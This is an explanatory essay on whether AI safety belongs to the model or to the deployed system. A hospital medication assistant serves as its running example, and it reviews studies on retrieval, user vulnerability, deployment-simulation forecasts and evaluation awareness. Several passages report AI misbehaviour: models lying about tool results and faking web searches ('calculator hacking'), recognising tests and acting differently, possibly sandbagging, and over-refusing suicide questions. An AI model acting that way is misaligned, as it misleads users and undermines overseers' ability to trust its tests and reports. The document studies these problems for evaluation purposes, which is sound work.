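Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to replace "model *M* is aligned" with a statement that names the model, the scaffolding, the context and the property measured. This is sensible and would have saved the hospital's managers much of the work of reading system cards. Scaffolding can make a system safer than the developer's results suggest, as well as less safe. In the paper's table, Claude scored 0.42 as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with the right instructions. These scores contradict the paper's proposal that evidence about a model gives "only an upper bound" for claims about a deployment, if that means a deployed system can't do better than its model did in a simpler test.

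### Is safety a property of the model?

If behaviour depends on three things, a model by itself might seem to be neither safe nor unsafe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024) featured on its website. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only if we specify a context.

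Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the linked web page, which is not part of the model's input. To reliably refuse phishing requests, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They make a similar point about disinformation. Someone can ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and add misleading context afterwards, so a model that never wrote anything false could still contribute to disinformation.

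The exceptions are outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material. The essay first included nonconsensual intimate images, but its authors withdrew that example when a reader objected that a model cannot know whether the person shown has consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all nude images, because refusing to produce them does much less harm than refusing to write emails.

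The hospital cannot use this essay to support its own case, because Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, where someone tries to do wrong with the model's help. They think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and biased outputs. They place over-reliance on flawed medical advice outside its scope, and say it makes sense to study models for that kind of harm. A patient who asks about a missed dose is not misusing the model, and if the model gives the wrong dose, the fault is at least partly in the model.

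Someone could accept the phishing example and still hold that safety is *sometimes* a model property. On this view, some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its surroundings, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right as advice about where to put safeguards. If a developer corrects a model's dangerous error about a drug, every deployer benefits at once, whereas a thousand hospitals writing their own corrections would each make different mistakes. But this doesn't settle where to test, because each hospital would still have to find out whether the correction holds when the model is given that hospital's instructions and leaflets.

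The two positions fit different questions. Whether a model knows enough to help a novice make a known chemical weapon depends largely on the model, so a developer can investigate it without knowing who the customers are. Anthropic answered a question of this kind when it placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1. Whether the model should help someone asking about solvents depends on context, because a chemistry teacher and an attacker may use the same words. Whether a hospital's assistant sends patients to emergency care in time depends on the model, the scaffolding and the patients.

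In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two sides of this division. Downstream safety is what safety engineers traditionally assess, which is the safety of a system in its context of use. They judge a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety covers concerns that do not depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb. Most statements in a system card are about upstream safety, while the hospital mostly needs to know about downstream safety.

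### Retrieved documents

The hospital plans to connect its assistant to drug leaflets through *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. In RAG, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Deployers use RAG to keep answers current and reduce invented facts. If the documents are harmless, it seems reasonable to expect the system to be at least as safe as the model alone.

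*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested this with eleven models and 5,592 questions that a model should refuse, covering 16 kinds of risk. Each model answered every question once by itself and again with five paragraphs retrieved from English Wikipedia. In a further run, the instructions also allowed the model to use its own knowledge, which made little difference. Llama Guard 2, a separate model trained to classify text, labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

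Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with retrieval. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and they spread from seven of the 16 risk categories to all of them. The documents were seldom the source of the unsafe content, since only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table separates the harmless sets from the rest for six of the models.

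| Model | Unsafe answers with no documents | With harmless documents | With documents containing a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The top three rows illustrate the formula. A buyer who looked only at the models by themselves would have seen all three as equally safe. But with harmless documents, the two Llama models gave unsafe answers more than ten times as often as Claude.

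When An and colleagues read a sample of the failures, they found that models had used harmless material to give harmful answers. In one case, a model used a passage about how police track vehicles by GPS to give advice on escaping pursuit. Models also added their own knowledge, although they were instructed to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarise sources is different enough that the model doesn't refuse it. They did not test this explanation.

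Gemma's good result is misleading. It correctly answered 42.5% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text and refused 22.2%, while most of the other models correctly answered about two thirds or more and refused hardly any. It often wrongly responded that the documents contained nothing relevant. A hospital that tested only for harmful answers could easily choose an assistant like this, and its patients would often get no help with their leaflets.

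A later experiment only partly confirms the finding about harmless documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using a search to find them. They put 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Every model gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave unsafe answers at roughly the same rate as with no documents, or a lower one. Phi-4's rate rose slightly from a very low level, and only Qwen 2.5 became much less safe. Random documents produced the safest behaviour, so a long prompt was not enough to cause the problem.

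The two studies' results may differ because they used different models and questions. They may also differ because An and colleagues counted a document as harmful only if two automated judges agreed, so some of their "harmless" documents may have contained part of an answer. The effect of truly harmless documents is therefore less certain than the 2025 paper suggests, and it seems to vary a lot between models. Documents that contain the answer have a much clearer effect.

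Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful responses to questions about suicide and self-harm when the documents they were given contained the answer. This matters for a hospital because drug leaflets have to describe overdoses. The hospital cannot remove those warnings, so it should test what its assistant tells someone in distress who asks about an overdose.

Retrieval may still be worthwhile. On harmless questions, Llama 3.1 answered 4.5% correctly by itself and 87.8% when given the right document. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser mixed in distracting documents, it answered 20.4% correctly. For the hospital, retrieval could therefore reduce wrong doses while making the assistant easier to misuse, and a single "safety" score would hide both effects. The size of the benefit would depend on how well the search finds the right leaflet.

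Neither study measured wrong medical advice. The 2026 benchmark deliberately excludes specialised advice because what counts as harmful there depends so much on context. It also excludes commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and includes only one run of each test. Agreement between the automated judges was only moderate in most comparisons. These experiments show that adding documents can substantially change a system's behaviour, but they don't provide an error rate for the hospital's own system.

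### Further training

Unlike scaffolding, *fine-tuning* changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new examples. A contractor might fine-tune the hospital's model on pharmacists' past replies so that it adopts the house style. The model would probably keep its name, but *M* in the formula would be different, and the developer's results would apply to the model before fine-tuning.

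An and colleagues describe Zephyr, an extreme example in the table above, as a version of Mistral fine-tuned with the safety alignment removed. Without documents, it gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for the two Mistral models in the study. The two Mistral models also differ considerably from each other, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but it does show how much safety can vary between related models.

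Most deployers don't want to remove safeguards, and Zephyr's figures do not predict how training on pharmacists' letters would affect a hospital's model. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer, and An and colleagues recommend safety training designed for retrieval if the model will be used with documents. Whether fine-tuning helps or harms, the hospital should ask its contractor if anyone has trained the model since the developer tested it. If someone has, the developer's results are evidence about an earlier version of the hospital's model.

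### Who is asking

Suppose an assistant tells someone with a sore knee to take ibuprofen with food and to see a doctor if the pain lasts. This is ordinary advice for a healthy 30-year-old man, but it could lead to serious bleeding in an 82-year-old woman on a blood thinner. An evaluator who saw only the question and the answer would rate the advice the same in both cases.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety ratings change when the evaluator knows who is asking. They based questions about health and money on Reddit posts and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients at low, medium and high vulnerability, considering income, illness, isolation and access to help. OpenAI's o3 model then rated the safety of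 each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular profile.

For a generic user, the answers' safety ratings averaged about 5 ("safe"). For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same answers dropped to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with all three models, in both health and finance. For users with medium vulnerability, ratings fell by about a point in health and hardly changed in finance. For users with low vulnerability, ratings stayed at 5 or rose towards 6, so the generic rating was slightly too cautious.

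The user's situation can change what the system outputs. It also determines how the same output affects the person who follows it, which is why the two ratings could differ when the answers were identical. The formula shows only the first effect. Even with a perfect prediction of *B*, the hospital would need to know its patients to estimate how much harm to expect.

Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users would get better advice if they mentioned their circumstances, by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They took the facts from two lists, one ranked by how relevant professionals considered them and the other by how likely ordinary users said they would be to mention them. The lists were nearly the same. In health, they shared on average 4.5 of their top five facts. Adding more facts raised ratings for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4,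 but a gap of about a point remained between the ratings with and without the full profile.

The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the AI judge against human experts, and they acknowledge that the numbers depend on the judge and its instructions. The judge might also rate more cautiously after reading a long description of a sick and isolated person, even if the advice is no worse for that person. Three profiles per level and theme cannot represent a population. The study covered single questions, so the models could not ask follow-up questions. People may also disclose less in practice than they say they would.

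Even so, the ibuprofen example doesn't depend on an AI judge, and hospitals serve many people like the 82-year-old woman. A hospital might respond by giving the assistant access to medication records, so that patients' safety doesn't depend on what they remember to mention. That would change the scaffolding, so earlier test results would no longer describe the system. It would also bring new risks, including errors in the records and breaches of privacy.

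### What people do with the answer

A wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose the assistant has 100,000 conversations a year and gives a wrong dose in one of every 500. If its answers go straight to patients, they would receive 200 wrong doses a year. If the assistant instead drafts replies for a pharmacist who catches nine errors in ten, 20 would reach patients. If the pharmacist is busy and catches only half, 100 would. The model and its error rate are the same in all three cases, so the developer's tests would give the same result for each.

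The user can also act as a check, if the answer makes checking possible. In one transcript from Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude warned that interactions between medicines depend on kidney function, which it could not verify from the conversation. That warning would give a patient with kidney disease a reason to call the pharmacy, which an equally accurate answer without it would not. But patients may stop reading a warning that appears under every answer, and Claude offered almost as much verification support on complete questions as on incomplete ones (0.75 against 0.79).

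This evidence is limited because the coders judged transcripts, and nobody observed a person reading the warning and deciding what to do. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a larger study with participants that would measure whether people's trust in a system follows its error rate. Until someone does this with the hospital's patients, it is only an assumption that they will check.

A deployer can easily record how many patients finish a conversation, how long it takes and whether they come back. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that such ordinary business figures measure whether a system meets the deployer's goals, not whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one. A patient who is confidently told the wrong dose may well finish quickly and leave satisfied.

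### Where behaviour carries over

Developers can fairly reply to much of this that they cannot test every deployment, and that buyers can compare models only if somebody tests them all under the same conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparability matters, although they think the field often puts it before validity. Standard tests are useful to deployers only if some results carry over from one setting to another, and in these studies many did.

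An and colleagues ranked their eleven models from safest to least safe, with and without retrieval. The rank correlation was about 0.83, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The three least safe models were the same in both rankings, and in the same order. Many of the questions that a model answered unsafely without retrieval also got unsafe answers with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained very safe in every condition. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will likely be the safest with it.

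In the stress test, GPT-4o's verification support was the same under all four sets of instructions, so its score as a plain chatbot would have exactly predicted its scores under the other three. The ratings in *Safe for Whom?* held up for people with low vulnerability, so a company whose customers are mostly healthy and financially secure would lose little by relying on the generic score.

A developer's results can also be too pessimistic for a different setting. An and colleagues used automated methods to find jailbreaks for Llama 3 8B without retrieval, then tried the same prompts with documents added. Most of them failed, which shows that an attack from a developer's report may not work on the deployer's system. New jailbreaks designed for the retrieval setting worked better, so adding documents doesn't protect against an attacker who knows how the system works.

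The models' ranking changed less than their error rates did when documents were added. Standard tests are therefore more useful for choosing between products than for deciding whether any of them is good enough. A hospital could reasonably rule out Zephyr based on its score without documents, but it could not have predicted from such scores that Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers would rise about thirtyfold.

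Even a safety ranking of models can mislead, because adding documents can change it. In the tests by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both with and without documents, as An and colleagues would have predicted. But Qwen fell from third safest without documents to least safe with relevant ones. A hospital that had shortlisted Qwen would have discovered the problem only after connecting it to the leaflets.

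## How well do a developer's pre-release tests predict behaviour in use?

A developer's results might not apply at the hospital because of its leaflets, instructions and patients. They could also be a poor guide to how the model behaves for the developer's own customers after release. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or harmful a system will be in use.

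In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that evaluations are less accurate for systems than for models, and less accurate still for several systems working together.

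These opinions do not show how wide the gap is. To measure it, someone has to forecast a model's behaviour from tests and then count what the model does after release, and usually only the developer can do the counting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did both for several versions of ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work for OpenAI and were studying its products, but they published several results that count against their method.

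### Replaying old conversations

The method is called *deployment simulation*. It replays real past conversations with a new model to forecast how that model will behave after release. It has five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
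2. They give this history to the new model, which writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The researchers add anything important to their list of known misbehaviours, fix the grading instructions for each one, and count. The share of replies that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

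Suppose a user once told ChatGPT about her tablets over several messages and then asked whether to take a missed dose late. In a replay, the new model would receive her messages and the old model's earlier answers, and would write only the reply to her last question. She cannot respond to that reply, so the replay cannot show how the conversation would have continued. The researchers simulated further turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

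The last step is unusual because most scores in a system card are not predictions of how often a behaviour will occur in use, so later events cannot prove them wrong.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, covering both forbidden content, such as hate, and misaligned conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They filed a first version on 6 March, improved the simulation after the model's release, filed new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes the next day. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

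### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used OpenAI's benchmark of challenging prompts, which come from real conversations. The other assumed that each misbehaviour would be as common as it had been with the preceding model.

The simulation was better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

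The 54% is close to chance partly because three of the six misses concerned extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted neither a rise nor a fall. The comparison also covers only the nine kinds of forbidden content for which OpenAI had challenging prompts. Across all the tracked misbehaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

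A score on selected prompts is even less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of the relevant challenging prompts, but in only 0.039% of its replies to real users. A deployer who used the first figure as an estimate of the second would overestimate it by a factor of almost 150.

The simulation's estimates of frequency were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, covering three models, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. But some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks the common ones above the rare ones will have a high correlation. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

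The registered statistical test gave a similar result. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than the unchanged-rate forecast did for 11 of 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
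| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, so it was more accurate than assuming no change. However, it also predicted that the new model would fabricate facts less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but the actual rate rose. A manager who relied on that forecast would have wrongly expected a safer model.

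The simulation beat a forecast that rates would stay the same for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is a real advantage, because a developer most needs warning of the larger changes. However, we can't tell which misbehaviours belong in which group until after release, when the forecast is no longer needed.

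The simulation also estimated frequency more accurately than the challenging prompts did for six of nine kinds of content (*p* = 0.047). The researchers do not call this result confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. They published that correction and also corrected, publicly, a copying error that had made their own method look better against the unchanged-rate forecast.

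None of the 20 categories covers a wrong dose. The graders counted a reply as fabricating facts only when the model's reasoning indicated that the information was untrue, so a wrong dose that the reasoning treated as correct would not count.

### Why some forecasts were badly wrong

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

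Two comparisons separated two possible sources of error. The first compared real use with GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the software that ran the replay. The second compared that replay with GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, using the same software, so only the conversations differed. The software caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

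The researchers suspect that they generated the replies with a different sampling pipeline from the one ChatGPT uses, and say they have since fixed this. Forecasts for later models should show whether the fix worked. OpenAI's staff had the right model, realistic conversations and detailed knowledge of their own product, but a mismatch in the surrounding software apparently still made some forecasts very inaccurate. This matters for the hospital because its system would differ from ChatGPT much more than the researchers' pipeline did.

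Misbehaviour rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the typical category, rates varied more during one model's period of use than they did from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its system prompts (its standing instructions to the model) during those periods, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from users. Whatever the cause, a forecast that is accurate at launch may be out of date months later. The researchers think replaying only the most recent conversations might help.

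The method can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their audit would have found it before release. That is encouraging, but it is a single, fairly common behaviour, and they ran the audit after they already knew about it. In about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. They take this as evidence that there was none above roughly three in 100,000 replies, on the assumption that the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. (Much rarer failures need different methods.)

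### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is fairly simple because the reply is mostly text. Replaying an agent's task is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as opening files or querying a database, and those files and databases will have changed by the time of the replay. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

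Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, for which they had the full state of the code. The second model had access to the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services.

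To check how realistic the simulations were, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

This shows that the imitation can look realistic to another model, but not that the forecasts are accurate. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were similar to the real ones, which is a good sign. For GPT-5.5, however, the study gives only forecasts and does not compare them with what happened later. The imitator was also built on GPT-5.4, so the judge might overlook the kinds of mistake that the imitator makes.

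OpenAI's figures for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra came from a similar replay of employees' coding tasks. They are more informative than a score on invented tasks, but the evidence that such replays predict behaviour after release is much weaker for coding agents than for chat.

### Evaluation awareness

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2 transcripts from traditional tests and real ChatGPT conversations.

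| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee it ("metagaming") | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

All three rates in the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This evidence suggests that replays are far more like real use than traditional tests are.

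The detector behind the figures in the top row was a separate run of GPT-5.2 that read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Its success shows that the tests were recognisable, but not that the model recognised them while it was answering. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detector mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

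The other two measures are better evidence of what happened during the test, but they depend on the model writing down its reasoning. None of the three shows how the model would have behaved if it had believed the test was real use. The researchers also used automated monitors to judge whether awareness had influenced the model's decisions, and the monitors found more influence in alignment tests than in replays. This is some evidence of an effect, but it comes from the model's reasoning rather than from a comparison of its behaviour in matched cases.

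Tests can make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it knows it is being watched. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is about. For example, a model might ignore a warning in a test of hacking skill because it treats the warning as part of the puzzle.

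The models that did better in that test still tended to do better in real use. When An and colleagues added documents to models, they similarly found that the ranking held up better than the rates. A test that models recognise may therefore still help a buyer choose between them, even if its failure rate is wrong.

Tests can also err in the other direction. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models could "sandbag" a test by deliberately doing worse than they can. A model might do this on a person's instructions, or to improve its chances of release. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, partly by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, but it accepts that its ways of measuring models' awareness of being tested are imperfect.

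The problem of evaluation awareness seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a substantive choice. They found fairly strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot correct for the influence. Similarly, thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

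The low rates of test recognition in the deployment simulation study came from GPT-5.2, an older model, so newer models may recognise replays more often. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* went too far in saying that the model doesn't realise it is being tested. OpenAI now warns that inconsistent simulated tool responses can show a model that its environment is artificial, even when the task came from a real user.

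### When the question changes

Even when a model doesn't recognise a test, it can behave differently than it does in use because the test asks a different kind of question from the one users ask. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, studied this using claims about cause and effect. For example, firms that adopt AI might have labour costs 15% lower on average, but this doesn't show that AI lowered them. Firms that are large or in certain industries might be more likely to adopt AI and also have lower labour costs for other reasons.

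Okumura wrote six such scenarios and gave each to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. In one version of the prompt, Okumura asked the model to examine the data academically, and in the other, to give advice that a manager could use in a meeting. Repeating each version ten times per model produced 480 responses. A response showed "causal caution" if it named a specific reason for doubt, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group.

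The models showed caution in 91.7% to 100% of responses to the academic prompt, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% of responses to the practical prompt. Almost all the cautious responses to the practical prompt came from one scenario, in which the manager asked how to judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, the manager wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, and only one of 200 responses showed caution.

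The models usually expressed the doubts when asked. After each practical response, Okumura asked the model to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. Where the first response had lacked caution, the second showed it in between 71.4% (Gemini) and 100% (GPT 5.5) of cases. A model could therefore do very well on a test of whether it *can* spot a weak causal claim, yet rarely mention the weakness to someone who wants advice.

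The contrast is probably exaggerated. The academic prompt also told the models to consider causal relationships, which is what Okumura was measuring. All the scenarios were about companies adopting AI, and all the prompts were in Japanese. Claude Opus 4.7 graded every response, including its own. Okumura, the sole author, checked 50 of the grades and agreed with 90% of them. The study is good evidence that wording can matter a great deal, but it doesn't establish how large the drop would be for other subjects.

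Nobody in the study asked about medicine, but patients make the same kind of inference. A woman whose rash cleared up after she stopped her tablets might ask the hospital's assistant how to tell her doctor that the tablets caused it. The rash might have cleared up anyway, and she may need the tablets. A model that would point this out in a test might only help her word the message.

### Longer conversations

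Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built, and that the claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". Its examples of what a safety evaluation can cover include a request for the right dose of a drug, where the user means no harm but a bad answer could cause it. Such a test is much closer to the hospital's problem than a test of whether a model refuses to discuss illegal substances.

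Refusal rates draw particular criticism because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but leave a person in crisis without support or directions to human help. Business Standard reports that Anthropic wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. It also says that an automated grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer contains a warning.

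Anthropic's other main complaint is about single-prompt tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". In one of Anthropic's examples, a user spends several messages disguising a romance scam as a search for a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question might look harmless by itself, but the whole conversation reveals the purpose.

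Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. If any reply is inappropriate, the whole conversation fails. This makes sense when one bad answer is enough to cause harm, but it makes results harder to compare. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, 9.6% of ten-reply conversations would fail. OpenAI's rates in the deployment simulation study are per reply, so comparing them with a rate per conversation requires converting one of them first.

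Anthropic's emphasis on long conversations is compatible with Williams and colleagues' finding that simulating extra turns added little. Their replays already included long conversations, because the sampled message could come at any point in a real one. They were also estimating how often things go wrong in ordinary use, where few people patiently work towards a scam. Anthropic's method is better suited to finding out whether such a person could succeed. It cannot show how often real users would try, because its simulated users are invented.

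### Whose conversations?

Only the developer can replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether outsiders could use public ones. They took 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to make their conversations public in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each.

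The public conversations were less useful than OpenAI's recent private data for predicting behaviour, but they still helped. Estimates based on them were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When the graders could not see it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although this difference could be due to chance.

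WildChat also gives a rough idea of the error when the replayed conversations come from the wrong population. If a forecast of 200 incidents were wrong by a factor of 2.44, the true number would be about 82 or 488. WildChat's users, like the people in OpenAI's private data, were at least members of the public using a general chatbot. The hospital's patients would differ from both groups because nearly all of them would be asking about medication, and no one has measured how much larger the error would be for them.

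The private data in the ChatGPT study came only from users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the products a hospital would most likely buy. It also excluded Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attached file, so a conversation in which a patient uploaded a photo of a prescription label would not have been in the sample. The researchers describe their estimates as most representative of this "filtered slice" of use. Even a perfect forecast for that slice would average over homework, recipes, computer code and everything else people ask ChatGPT about.

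A developer could come closer by replaying only conversations about medication and publishing a separate rate for them. The replies would still come from a model without the hospital's instructions and leaflets, and OpenAI's trouble with its own replay software suggests that this could matter a lot. Once the service had been in use, the hospital could replay its own patients' conversations through its own system whenever the developer offered a new model, but before opening it would have no conversations to replay.

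## How far can outsiders rely on a developer's account of its own tests?

Until the hospital opens its service, nearly everything it knows about the model's past behaviour comes from the company that sells the model. Philosophers call it *testimony* when we believe something because someone told us, without checking it ourselves. Most of what we know about medicine comes this way, so testimony isn't weak evidence in itself. Its strength depends on whether the speakers know the subject and would tell us bad news.

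Developers know their models better than anyone else does, but they may lack expertise in a field like pharmacy, where the models are used. Staff who are excellent at spotting a hidden attack may have little idea which dosing errors kill people.

Candour is harder to judge, because the developer earns money when the hospital believes that the model is safe. The managers can allow for this without suspecting anyone of lying. Suppose that before reading the system card, they think there is a 50% chance that the model is safe enough for their purposes. They also think the developer would publish a favourable report 90% of the time if the model was safe enough, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. A favourable report should then raise their confidence only to 60%. If they thought the developer would publish a favourable report about an inadequate model only 10% of the time, the report should raise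 their confidence to 90%.

Outsiders can trust a developer's admissions more than its favorable claims. OpenAI, for example, had little reason to say that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor unless it was true. A system card with several such admissions is also some evidence that the developer isn't hiding other faults, although a company could admit small faults to seem honest about large ones.

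A report can also mislead without containing a false number. Suppose a developer compares two equally safe models on twenty tests, and luck decides which model does better on each. The newer model would come out ahead on about ten. If the developer published only those ten, the newer model would look safer even though every figure was correct. The managers should therefore ask about all the tests the developer ran, including any it didn't publish. They should also ask which version it tested, because a company can update a product without renaming it.

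### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals already have long experience of relying on a developer's figures, for a much simpler kind of AI than a language model. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, built a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

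Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

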